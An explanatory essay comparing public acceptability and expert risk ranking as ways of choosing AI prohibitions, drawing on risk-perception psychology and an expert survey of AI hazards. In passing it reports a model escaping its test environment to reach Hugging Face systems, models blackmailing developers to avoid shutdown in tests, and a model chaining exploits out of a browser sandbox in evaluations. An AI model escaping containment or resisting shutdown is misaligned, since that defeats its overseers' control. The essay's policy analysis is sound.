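# Public Acceptability and Expert Risk Ranking in Choosing AI Prohibitions

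## What does it mean to choose AI prohibitions by public acceptability or by expert ranking?

An AI prohibition is a rule that forbids some use or behaviour of artificial intelligence outright. Governments, international bodies and companies write lists of them. The European Union's AI Act bans, among other uses, social scoring (rating citizens on their conduct) and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools (Randolph and Rotenberg, 2024, *The AI Red Line Challenge*). In 2021 all 193 member states of UNESCO adopted a recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to drop its own limits on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War, according to the organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign for an international list.

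People drawing up a list of AI prohibitions can use public acceptability, meaning how widely people find an act intolerable, or an expert risk ranking, in which specialists order hazards by how probable and how severe they judge each one to be. Both methods would presumably support prohibiting an AI with the authority to launch nuclear weapons. The decision is harder when only one method supports a prohibition.

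### Two bans

A ban on AI systems that pass themselves off as human, for example, is easy to explain because it requires a machine that talks to you to tell you that it is a machine. Most people have encountered fraud and can see how a convincing fake person would help a fraudster, so the ban needs little defence.

A different sort of proposal would ban any model above a certain level of skill at breaking into computers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities in its models, defines such a level. A model is "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems with no human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a broad goal. Experts would have to interpret almost every phrase in that definition, for example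 by deciding how many systems count as "many" and how well defended they must be.

OpenAI itself took weeks to decide whether a coming model called Astra had reached the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, it said only that it "cannot rule out" that level. It had decided by 1 September, and *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the grounds. Astra had a perfect score on a public test of exploit-writing, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the test's problems in its training data, so staff built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. In assessments led by experts, Astra then built an attack that escaped a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary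 user's rights to full control. A member of the public who wanted to check whether Astra had reached the Critical level would have had to take most of this evidence on trust.

Two days later OpenAI released the model. That broke no rule, because the Critical level was never a ban.

### Prohibition, threshold and managed risk

Campaigners call a prohibition a "red line". The alternative is risk management, which permits the activity but requires someone to limit the danger through testing, monitoring, reporting or safeguards. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of AI red lines partly to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and land mines, which rest on the premise that some risks require "prohibition rather than managed mitigation".

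The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which nine heads of state or government and nine companies signed on 9 November, is a recent example of pure risk management. The signatories promise to build common evaluations and share warnings of serious incidents, and the developers among them also promise to install mechanisms for shutting models down. The declaration does not prohibit any use or behaviour. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a research and advocacy group, complained that the declaration was too weak. Two years earlier, Randolph and Rotenberg had made the underlying point that an impact assessment has real consequences only if "no go" is one of its possible outcomes.

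Prohibitions can restrict how people use AI or how AI systems behave. A law that stops a government from scoring its citizens is a use prohibition. A rule that an AI system must not copy itself without authorisation is a behaviour prohibition, and it applies whoever is asking, even if the system would be copying itself to finish a legitimate job for its user. Impersonation can fall under either kind. The essay *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, includes both a rule against directing a system to mimic someone and a rule that systems be built so that they never claim to be human. The distinction affects enforcement because a state can punish a person after the offence, whereas a behaviour prohibition may require the developer to show before release that the system will comply.

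A capability threshold is a level of measured ability above which a developer may not build or release a model without specified safeguards. It becomes a prohibition only if nobody can meet that condition or the rule-maker removes it. OpenAI's framework bars the deployment of a model at the "High" level until the company has sufficiently minimised the risks, and at the "Critical" level it also requires safeguards during development. With Astra, the company delayed parts of the work, strengthened its protections, restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and judged the remaining risk low enough. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

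The organisers of the Global Call blur this difference. They cite company frameworks as examples of red lines already in operation, and quote OpenAI's undertaking to halt development of a Critical cyber model until it has specified adequate safeguards. That is a conditional permission, because development can resume once the safeguards are specified. The pledge that leading AI companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024 is also conditional, since it concerns risks that would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated".

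What a threshold measures is ability, and ability is only one ingredient of harm. Jackson and colleagues call capabilities "risk sources, not risks in themselves", because the damage also depends on who gets hold of the model, what they attack and how well the target defends itself. The quantity that a risk ranking tries to capture is expected harm: the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, summed over the possibilities. In symbols,

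*E* = *p*₁*h*₁ + *p*₂*h*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*h*ₙ

where *h* is the size of a harm and *p* its probability. A one-in-a-hundred chance of 10,000 deaths therefore counts the same as 100 certain deaths. For most catastrophic AI hazards nobody has good values for *p*. Jackson and colleagues find that work on them remains mainly qualitative, with few methods for attaching probabilities to scenarios, so an expert ranking of AI hazards is for now a ranking of informed opinions.

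Salience is the amount of attention an issue gets from the public, the media and politicians, however severe it is. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that one of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and 15 US state attorneys general demanded that evidence be kept. In September Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, asked countries to agree on international red lines. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, quotes his description of a "too powerful" AI as one that escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off. Türk chose two acts that anyone can picture rather than a score or level of ability. Both acts had precedents, the first in that summer's news and the second in published tests of models. An incident or a well-chosen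 description can thus make a technical danger easy to grasp without changing its probability.

### Three properties of a good red line

In March 2025 the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight other members of a World Economic Forum council on the future of AI set out what a good red line would look like. Their essay, the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, names three desirable properties:

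- **Clarity.** The forbidden behaviour should be well defined and measurable.
- **Obvious unacceptability.** A violation should be a severe harm and should clearly offend society's norms.
- **Universality.** The line should hold across contexts, places and times.

They also said that a red line meant to raise engineering standards should be hard to comply with, requiring much more than a simple filter on a model's output. This condition has had less attention.

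Russell and his co-authors then listed nine candidate behaviours, including impersonating a human and breaking into computer systems, but stressed that they were not recommending any of them for regulation. They also conceded that some don't meet the criteria they had set. Advice on weapons of mass destruction is hard to define, because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and background. Defamation has grey areas, and its definition varies between legal systems, as do the categories of people whom discrimination law protects.

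The concession about weapons matters because few people would find help with a biological weapon acceptable, yet a ban on it is hard to define clearly. The essay on the OECD's site includes "power-seeking" and self-replication, which also differ in clarity. A system that gathers more computing power may be seeking influence or just doing its job efficiently, and a tester would struggle to tell which, whereas making an unauthorised copy is an identifiable event. If a list includes copying but leaves out power-seeking, the drafters may have chosen what they could test, regardless of public feeling. Anyone who wants to show that lists follow public feeling has to rule out that explanation.

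The second property is also flawed because it combines severe harm, which depends on consequences, with a breach of social norms, which depends on how people react. A chatbot that answers a customer's question about a late parcel without disclosing that it is an AI breaks a social norm but does little harm in that conversation. A model with Critical cyber skills on a company's server could do enormous damage if someone misused it, even though its presence there breaks no norm that most people have heard of.

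Russell and his co-authors require an act to be both severely harmful and obviously unacceptable. This test excludes acts that are merely distasteful, but it also excludes severe harms that repel nobody, which is the omission that critics of acceptable lists worry about. Readers may miss this second exclusion because the test includes the words "severe harms", so they may assume that any severe harm passes. It is safer to separate the two criteria, using "obvious unacceptability" only for acts that nearly everyone would call intolerable without needing an argument, and assessing severity as expected harm.

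### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The largest attempt to turn these ideas into an agreement is the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which launched on 22 September 2025 during the UN General Assembly. CeSIA and The Future Society, another non-profit group, manage it. More than 200 prominent people and 50 organisations signed at the launch, and the totals have since passed 300 and 90. The call's signatories, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, ask governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The call does not endorse any particular line, though the organisers' examples include impersonation and cyber-offence.

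Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who heads CeSIA, said at the launch that even countries with no shared aims for AI need to settle which things it must never do (quoted in holo.mg's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity*, 2025). In its FAQ, the campaign says that red lines are feasible because they are the "lowest common denominator on which states can agree". It makes a separate claim that their primary purpose is to prevent the most severe and potentially irreversible harms.

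Those promises could conflict. A lowest common denominator is whatever remains after every party has struck out what it won't accept, and each extra party can only shorten the list. Nothing in that procedure keeps the worst hazards on it. The organisers argue that the two should coincide because the gravest disasters would cross borders, so even rival governments share an interest in preventing them. That's a reasonable argument, but governments can share an interest in avoiding a disaster without agreeing on a rule, particularly when the rule would bind the leading country more tightly than the rest. In September 2026 President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to the Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

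The campaign's deadline is now weeks away. On 23 November 2026, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking member states to "begin discussions", and only on a risk management framework. He wants states to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also repeated his support for a ban on autonomous weapons. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) quotes him calling the idea of a machine that chooses whom to kill "absolutely unacceptable". For advanced models in general, he proposed shared testing, standards and independent oversight. One official's remarks on one day are weak evidence, but they illustrate the pattern critics have in mind, in which hazards that people can picture are banned while technical ones are handled through a framework.

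### The charge and its three parts

The charge against choosing by acceptability is that such a list misses the worst hazards. It sounds like a single claim, but it needs three things to be true:

1. The public and the experts rank hazards differently.
2. Actual lists of prohibitions follow the public's ranking.
3. The result is more harm than a different list would allow.

Evidence that the public and experts rank AI hazards differently does not show that prohibition lists follow the public's ranking, though it is often offered as if it did. Surveys could find a wide gap between the two rankings even if experts such as Hinton and Bengio had written the lists without considering public opinion. Nor does a list's resemblance to the public's ranking show that its authors chose prohibitions for their public acceptability. They might have copied older human rights law or kept to what they could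 define. The public and experts can also disagree about more than the order of hazards. They may rank hazards the same way but disagree about how large each one is, or agree on the size of a danger but disagree about whether to ban the AI use that causes it.

The claim about harm is the hardest to establish, because it compares the list we have with one that nobody adopted. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a ban on impersonation would avert 10 units of expected harm a year and a campaign for it has a 60% chance of success, while a ban on models with Critical cyber skills would avert 100 units but has a 5% chance. A campaigner who can pursue only one ban would then expect to avert 6 units with the first and 5 with the second. If the second ban's chance rose to 10%, it would avert 10 units in expectation, and the campaigner should switch to it. Experts on AI risk can help estimate how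 much harm a ban would avert, but they have no special authority on its chance of being adopted, which is a political question and depends partly on public revulsion.

A campaigner may be able to pursue more than one prohibition. In 1988 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission banned lawn darts, a garden game, after what Randolph and Rotenberg call "just a few deaths". Lawn darts can't have ranked high among the dangers to Americans that year by expected harm. The commission would deserve criticism for the ban only if the ban had used up attention or political support needed to address a worse hazard.

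## How do people judge risk, and why do their rankings differ from experts'?

Psychologists tested the first part of that charge, that the public and experts rank hazards differently, decades before anyone proposed a red line for AI. They studied how people judged the risks of nuclear power, pesticides, handguns and power mowers, and this research still shapes how people talk about public fear of technology.

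In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to answer the question "How safe is safe enough?" by looking at the risks that societies already tolerate. He assumed that trial and error had brought familiar activities close to the best balance of risk and benefit. From historical data he concluded that the public will accept roughly 1,000 times more risk from a voluntary activity, such as skiing, than from an involuntary one, such as eating food preservatives, that offers the same benefit. But a society can tolerate a hazard for years without anyone having agreed to it. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein recall in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that doubts about Starr's assumptions led their group to ask people directly.

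### Thirty hazards, nine scales

In the psychometric paradigm, people rate many hazards on many qualities, and researchers work out which qualities predict how risky a hazard seems. In the best-known study, 95 lay people rated 30 activities and technologies. Some belonged to the League of Women Voters, a US civic organisation, or were married to members. Others were college students or members of the Active Club, a business and professional group. Fifteen people who worked in risk assessment served as the experts.

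The participants first rated overall risk. According to *Rating the Risks*, which the same three psychologists published in 1979, each person ranked the hazards, gave the least risky one a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so a 200 meant "twenty times as risky". The researchers then took each group's geometric mean, a kind of average that limits the effect of one person's very high score.

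Participants then rated each risk on nine seven-point scales. They rated whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether death is immediate or delayed, whether those exposed understand the risk, whether scientists understand it, whether a person can control it, and whether it is new. The other scales covered whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people can think about it calmly or dread it, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal. Participants separately judged how far each risk should change. An answer above 1 meant that society should take "serious action, such as legislation to restrict its practise".

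Many of these scales overlap. A hazard that people rate as voluntary, for instance, usually also gets high marks for being controllable and well known. Factor analysis is a statistical method that looks for a few underlying quantities that could produce such overlaps. The researchers averaged each rating across people, which left one score per hazard per scale, and looked for two factors that would approximately reproduce the scores:

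*r*ⱼₖ ≈ *a*ₖ*D*ⱼ + *b*ₖ*U*ⱼ

Here *r*ⱼₖ is the average rating of hazard *j* on scale *k*, minus that scale's mean. *D*ⱼ and *U*ⱼ are the hazard's positions on the two factors, and *a*ₖ and *b*ₖ show how strongly scale *k* reflects each factor. Researchers name the factors themselves, based on which scales go with each one, so the names are interpretations.

### Dread and the unknown

The first factor, dread risk, combines lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and unfair distribution. The second, unknown risk, covers hazards that people see as new, unobservable, delayed in their effects and poorly understood. Nuclear reactors and DNA technology scored high on both factors. Nerve gas and large dams scored high only on dread, microwave ovens and water chlorination only on unknown risk, and bicycles on neither. Ratings of a larger set of hazards on 18 scales produced much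 the same two factors, and several studies added a third for the number of people exposed.

Dread is the factor that matters most for prohibitions. Slovic and colleagues found that the higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier lay people thought it was and the more they wanted the risk reduced and strict regulation used to reduce it. Across the 30 hazards, perceived risk and the desire to reduce it had a correlation of 0.81 (where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). The experts' risk judgements had little to do with dread or the other factor.

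The unknown factor helps explain why some small accidents have large consequences. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania killed nobody at the time, yet it led to stricter regulation and reduced reactor operation worldwide. To find out why, the researchers asked 78 students to imagine that each of 30 hazards had caused an accident that killed one or two people, and to rate how much each accident would serve as a warning of similar or worse ones to come. These ratings correlated 0.58 with dread, 0.71 with unknown risk and 0.92 with the two combined.

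An earlier and much smaller study had 21 women compare ten invented accidents. In one, a bus skidded on ice and 27 people died. In another, a reactor core partly melted, killing one person but releasing no radiation outside the plant. The women's ratings of grief and suffering rose with the number of deaths, but their own worry, and the effort they thought investigators should make, rose with how much the accident revealed. That's reasonable, because people learn almost nothing new about buses when one skids on ice, but they may learn something about every reactor of the same design from a partial meltdown.

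### What lay people meant by "risk"

Slovic used the table of results again in *Perception of risk* (1987), an article in the journal *Science*. These are ten of its 30 rows, with 1 as the riskiest:

| Activity or technology | Experts | League of Women Voters | Students | Active Club |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 20 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Motor vehicles | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Handguns | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
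| Smoking | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Pesticides | 8 | 9 | 4 | 15 |
| Mountain climbing | 29 | 15 | 22 | 12 |
| Swimming | 10 | 19 | 30 | 17 |
| X-rays | 7 | 22 | 17 | 24 |
| Food preservatives | 14 | 25 | 12 | 28 |
| Vaccinations | 25 | 30 | 29 | 29 |

Nuclear power and X-rays both expose people to radiation, and the League and the experts placed them in opposite orders.

The researchers found technical estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the hazards. The experts' risk scores correlated 0.92 with those estimates, so the experts seem to have taken "risk" to mean roughly deaths per year. The correlations for the League, the students and the Active Club were 0.62, 0.50 and 0.56.

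Lay people who are asked to estimate annual deaths give answers that resemble the technical estimates, according to Slovic and colleagues. When they are asked about "risk", they also consider other things. *Rating the Risks* shows that four factors predicted the League's and the students' risk scores almost perfectly, with a multiple correlation of 0.95: expected deaths in an ordinary year, how many times worse a disastrous year would be, dread, and the chance that a mishap would be fatal.

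Part of the disagreement over nuclear power was nevertheless about facts. Almost 40% of respondents expected it to cause more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were a disastrous one, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. A US government study had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths, and the odds against one that bad in the following year at about 2,000,000 to 1. Prompt deaths exclude later deaths from cancer, but those are unlikely to explain the whole difference between respondents' expectations and the study's estimates.

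The disagreement over definitions is harder to settle, because someone has to decide what counts as a harm before expected harm can be calculated. Fischhoff and two colleagues tried to build a broader measure for energy technologies, using a weighted sum of deaths, illness, dread and unknown risk. The technologies' ranking changed with the weights and with the components they included. Slovic and colleagues concluded that choosing a definition of risk is a political act, and that scientists have no special authority over it. An expert ranking by annual deaths also depends on such a choice, even if nobody made it deliberately.

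### How far apart are the lists?

The other 29 rows of this table give a better idea of how much the two groups disagreed than the nuclear power row, which is the one people usually cite. Spearman's rank correlation summarizes the whole comparison in one number, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exactly reversed ones. The results below are new calculations from the published ranks, not Slovic's own figures.

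Take each hazard's rank in the League's list, subtract its rank in the experts' list, and square the difference. Nuclear power gives (1 − 20)² = 361, X-rays give (22 − 7)² = 225 and motor vehicles give (2 − 1)² = 1. The squares for all 30 hazards add up to 1,828. With *n* hazards and differences *d*, the formula is

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 1,828) / (30 × 899) ≈ 0.59

The two lists agree moderately. Nine of the 30 hazards, including smoking, handguns and pesticides, differ by no more than two places between the lists. Nuclear power accounts for about a fifth of the total disagreement. If you remove it and renumber the remaining 29 hazards, the squared rank differences add up to 1,390 and the correlation rises to about 0.66. X-rays and mountain climbing then have the largest gaps.

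The lay groups in these studies did not share a single ranking. By the same calculation, the League and the Active Club agreed closely (0.92), but the students agreed with the Active Club (0.67) hardly more than with the experts (0.64). Students ranked pesticides fourth and food preservatives 12th, while the club ranked them 15th and 28th.

All of these figures depend on which 30 hazards the researchers picked, and ranks don't show how large the gaps between hazards are. For someone drafting prohibitions, agreement at the top of the list also matters more than a correlation over the whole list, because only a few of the highest-ranked hazards will be prohibited. The League's five riskiest items were nuclear power, motor vehicles, handguns, smoking and motorcycles. The experts' five were motor vehicles, smoking, alcohol, handguns and surgery. The two lists share three items, but the experts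 ranked nuclear power, the League's first item, far below their top five.

### How attention grows

People without statistics to hand often judge how common an event is by how easily they can recall examples, a shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic. It works fairly well because common events are generally easier to recall, but a recent flood or a film about a shark can also make examples easier to recall.

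Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, studied the effect with 41 causes of death. People knew roughly which causes were common, but they overestimated rare ones and underestimated frequent ones. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that participants thought accidents killed as many people as diseases, although diseases killed about 15 times as many. They also thought homicide killed as many people as stroke, although stroke killed about 11 times as many.

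A follow-up study counted reports of death in two newspapers on opposite coasts of the United States. Both ran more than three times as many articles about accidents as about diseases. With true death rates held constant, the number of deaths each paper reported for a cause correlated 0.89 and 0.85 with people's estimates of deaths from that cause. Slovic and his co-authors did not treat this as proof that coverage shapes people's estimates, because editors may print what their readers already care about.

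People's estimates of the number of deaths were much less stable than their ranking of the causes. Before they started, some participants were told correctly that motor accidents killed about 50,000 Americans a year, and others that electrocution killed about 1,000. For some causes, the two groups' estimates differed by as much as a factor of five. Survey answers about the size of a danger may therefore reflect how the question is worded.

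Availability also makes reassurance difficult. Slovic and colleagues imagine an engineer who defends burying nuclear waste in a salt bed by listing every way radioactivity could escape and explaining why each is improbable. The audience may leave thinking they had no idea so many things could go wrong.

Experts use shortcuts too once they run out of data. In one study, seven internationally known engineers predicted the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and all seven ranges missed. If the engineers had judged their own uncertainty correctly and independently, all seven would miss about once in 128 tries. In another study, experienced car mechanics looked at a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, from which the researchers had removed several branches. The mechanics were almost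 as bad as lay people at noticing how much was missing. In the 30-hazard study, experts' judgments closely matched annual deaths partly because there were decades of records for things like cars and handguns, which don't exist for a new technology.

Memory and newspapers only partly explain why one accident changes an industry while another is forgotten within a week. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) borrows a model from communications theory, in which news of a hazard passes through "stations" such as scientists, agencies, journalists, campaigners and groups of friends. Each station strengthens some parts of the message and drops others before passing it on. The amount of coverage matters, as do open disputes between experts, dramatic details and symbols such as a mushroom cloud. People then respond politically or as consumers, and their responses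 have further effects. After Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, worldwide consumption of the cheese fell by over 25%. The drop also affected French makers, who had at first been pleased by their rivals' trouble.

The process can also reduce concern. The article's examples of hazards that got too little attention include smoking, indoor radon and driving without a seat belt. For a list of prohibitions, reduced concern is more worrying than increased concern, because nobody campaigns to prohibit a severe hazard that nobody talks about.

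Kasperson and his co-authors found the same filtering in expert work. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency was assessing ethylene dibromide, a chemical that farmers used to fumigate soil and grain. The public was anxious about food and groundwater, so the agency concentrated on those, although it knew that leaded petrol was also a significant source of exposure. Journalists and politicians then heard about cancer risks from food and water but not from the air. Public concern had partly shaped the expert assessment, which makes the assessment a poor independent check on that concern.

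The framework's main weakness is that it needs a baseline level of risk but denies that there is any "true" risk that society then distorts. It was meant to explain why risks that technical experts consider minor cause so much alarm, and a risk can only be "amplified" relative to some original level, which is usually taken to be the experts'. The paper introducing it also says plainly that it is a framework and not yet a theory, and that it cannot promise to predict which hazards will cause alarm.

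In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) explain more specifically how concern can reinforce itself. An availability cascade begins when some people express alarm. Others who know little about the subject take the alarm as evidence, and their own comments make the danger even easier to recall. People may also repeat a fear, or keep quiet about their doubts, to protect their reputations and avoid looking callous. Kuran and Sunstein call activists and others who understand this process and try to start it "availability entrepreneurs". One of their main cases is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State that stood on buried chemical waste.

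True beliefs can also spread through cascades, so finding a cascade does not show that a belief is false. Researchers could, however, test the reputational part of the explanation. If people repeat a fear for the sake of appearances, they should express less of it in an anonymous survey than in public. The kind of dread recorded in the psychometric studies should appear in both settings.

### Criticisms of the method

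The strong correlations in this research come from averages. Across the 30 hazards, average dread correlated 0.68 with average perceived risk. Slovic and colleagues later examined whether, for each hazard, the people who dreaded it more also thought it riskier. That correlation averaged only 0.19. Squaring these correlations shows that dread accounts for about 46% of the variation in average perceived risk across hazards, but under 4% of the variation among people judging the same hazard.

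They had an answer, though they claimed only "modest support" for applying the theory to individuals. People fill in scales carelessly or use the numbers differently, and averaging removes much of that noise. If nearly everyone dreads a hazard, dread also can't explain why some people worry about it more than others. Gardner and colleagues had avoided this problem in 1982 by recruiting people likely to disagree about nuclear power, from members of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, to nuclear engineers. They found many of the same relationships among their 367 respondents. Averages are what matter for comparing hazards, but they are much less useful for predicting which voters will support a ban.

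Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist, was one of the method's most persistent critics. In *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, he argues that the model leaves most of the variation in perceived risk unexplained, that novelty matters little and that researchers have measured dread badly. The first objection is fair for individual ratings but not for averages. The objection about dread is harder to answer. Someone who thinks a technology is very dangerous will probably also say that people dread it, so the dread rating may be a result of perceived risk rather than a cause, and correlations can't show which.

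The scales may also suggest concerns to people who wouldn't otherwise have raised them. Participants asked about future generations express concern for them. When Earle and Lindell used open-ended questions about hazardous industrial sites, no participants mentioned future generations.

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk*, reviewed nine studies and found little good evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public or more accurately. The studies often defined "expert" loosely and rarely controlled for differences in age, sex or education that might have produced the same gap. The 30-hazard study is open to these objections. It had only 15 experts, and no one specializes in hazards as varied as vaccines, handguns and mountain climbing. Its 0.92 correlation may reflect how the experts understood the word "risk" more than how much they knew.

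Sjöberg himself reports a narrower gap, in which experts perceive most risks much as the public does but judge a risk to be drastically smaller when they are responsible for managing it. He uses this finding to criticize the belief that experts are objective. The choice of experts could therefore decide the result. A panel of nuclear engineers might rank nuclear power very differently from a panel of risk assessors from other fields. The evidence supports a difference between particular groups on particular hazards, but not a general rule that experts see the real danger and the public doesn't.

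*Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024) confirms part of the original findings with far more data. It introduced the Basel Risk Norms, which cover 1,004 risks. About 1,500 people rated how risky the items were, and a separate group of 2,360 rated them on the nine traditional scales, a method from the 1970s. A model based on those scale ratings explained 81.8% of the variation in average perceived risk among items it had not been trained on.

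The two factors did less well, though dread has held up better than the two-factor map as a whole. The first factor still resembled dread and had a correlation of 0.82 with perceived risk. The second explained only slightly more of the variation in the ratings than the third, fourth or fifth, and some of the scales that should have belonged to "unknown risk" were at least as closely related to the first factor.

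Hussain and colleagues also tried to predict perceived risk without asking anyone about control or catastrophe. They used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a word's meaning. Some embeddings were based on which words appear near each other in large collections of text, and others on the words people think of when they see a given word. The best combination of the two predicted perceived risk about as well as the nine scales did. Adding the word-association data to the scales raised the explained variation to 91.0%, largely because the data captured words' emotional tone and familiarity, which the scales had partly missed. Much of how risky people think a hazard is can therefore be predicted from its name and the associations it has for them.

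Artificial intelligence is one of the 1,004 items, but its ranking is a poor guide to current opinion because the researchers finished collecting ratings on 10 October 2022, before ChatGPT's public launch. Each item is also only a word or two long, so "artificial intelligence" gets a single score for everything from social scoring to automated hacking. Slovic and colleagues had noticed the same problem with "railroads", which combined collisions, derailments and fires. They left open whether dread and unknown risk would also distinguish between hazards within one technology.

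## Which AI hazards do experts rank highest, and how firm is the ranking?

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a public database of 1,725 risks found in 74 earlier frameworks. Most of these risks are grouped into 24 categories. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues used those categories to ask 272 experts from 37 countries how much harm AI might do between late 2025 and late 2030.

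The study was a Delphi survey, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's reasons and may revise their answers. The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people finished all three. Between rounds, the panellists saw charts of the group's answers, one another's comments, and AI-generated summaries of those comments.

### Five levels of harm

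For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. "Substantial" meant, for example, 1 to 99 deaths or a loss of $1 million to $100 million. "Severe" meant up to a million deaths or a loss of $100 million to $10 billion. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a comparable harm such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. Experts did this once for "business as usual", in which nobody adds new protections against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and organisations take cost-effective steps.

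The researchers then numbered the levels from 1 to 5 and weighted each number by its probability:

*S* = 1*p*₁ + 2*p*₂ + 3*p*₃ + 4*p*₄ + 5*p*₅

MIT FutureTech, which ran the study with the University of Queensland, gives an example on its web page *Severity × Likelihood*. Probabilities of 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5% for the five levels from negligible to catastrophic produce a severity of 2.55.

These five risks had the highest mean severity under business as usual:

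| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations | Experts claiming expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% | 120 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% | 68 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% | 84 |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% | 80 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 10% or less | 71 |

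The category "dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, weapons design, hacking and self-copying, which could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or an AI's own misdirected goals. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers only harm that people do deliberately using AI. "Competitive dynamics" is the race between companies or states that pushes them to release unsafe systems. "False information" is what AI systems spread by mistake, and deliberate disinformation had its own category.

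Overreliance and unsafe use, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots and trusting them in a medical emergency, ranked 20th of 24. AI welfare, the possible mistreatment of AI systems, also got low ratings. Saeri and colleagues left it out of their main charts because the scale had no measure of harm to an AI, and they caution against taking those ratings to mean the risk is unimportant. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and no risk, however low on the list, fell below 5% even with mitigations.

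Mitigations lowered the mean severity of every risk by between 0.36 and 0.53 points and changed which risks stood out. Competitive dynamics fell from 16.6% to 7%. Environmental harm, which wasn't in the original top five, now tied with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks at 12%, and inequality and unemployment joined power centralization at 11%. Experts may have thought some risks were easier to reduce, or the highest numbers may have had more room to fall. The study can't separate these explanations. The researchers also described the mitigations in a single sentence because they worried that a specific budget would anchor people's answers, so each expert may have imagined different policies.

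### How much of the order is noise?

The risks ranked first and fifth are 0.05 points apart on a scale from 1 to 5. If the experts on false information had moved five of their 100 points from "substantial" to "severe", that risk would have tied for first place.

The estimated chances of catastrophe are further apart, but all five 95% intervals include the range from 16.9% to 18.1%. Two risks can still differ when their intervals overlap. A rough calculation from the published intervals, which treats the two sets of raters as independent, puts dangerous capabilities 8.7 percentage points above false information, with an interval of about 2 to 15 points, so that gap is probably real. The same calculation shows no clear difference between dangerous capabilities and any of the other three risks.

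The ranking also depends on whether you sort hazards by mean severity or by chance of catastrophe. Experts gave AI misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its designers or users don't want, about a 17% chance of catastrophe, compared with 12.8% for false information. But false information made the top five on mean severity and misalignment did not, so someone who drafted prohibitions from that list alone could miss misalignment. Misalignment is the category closest to loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system that acts against their wishes.

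For a drafter who cares about expected harm, the chance of catastrophe is a better guide than mean severity, because each step up the severity scale adds only one point but multiplies the financial loss by about a hundred or more. Suppose one risk is certain to do substantial harm, while another has a 50% chance of doing negligible harm and a 50% chance of killing more than a million people. Both have a mean severity of 3, but the first kills at most 99 people and the second kills more than 500,000 on average. The risks with the highest estimated chance of catastrophe are dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks.

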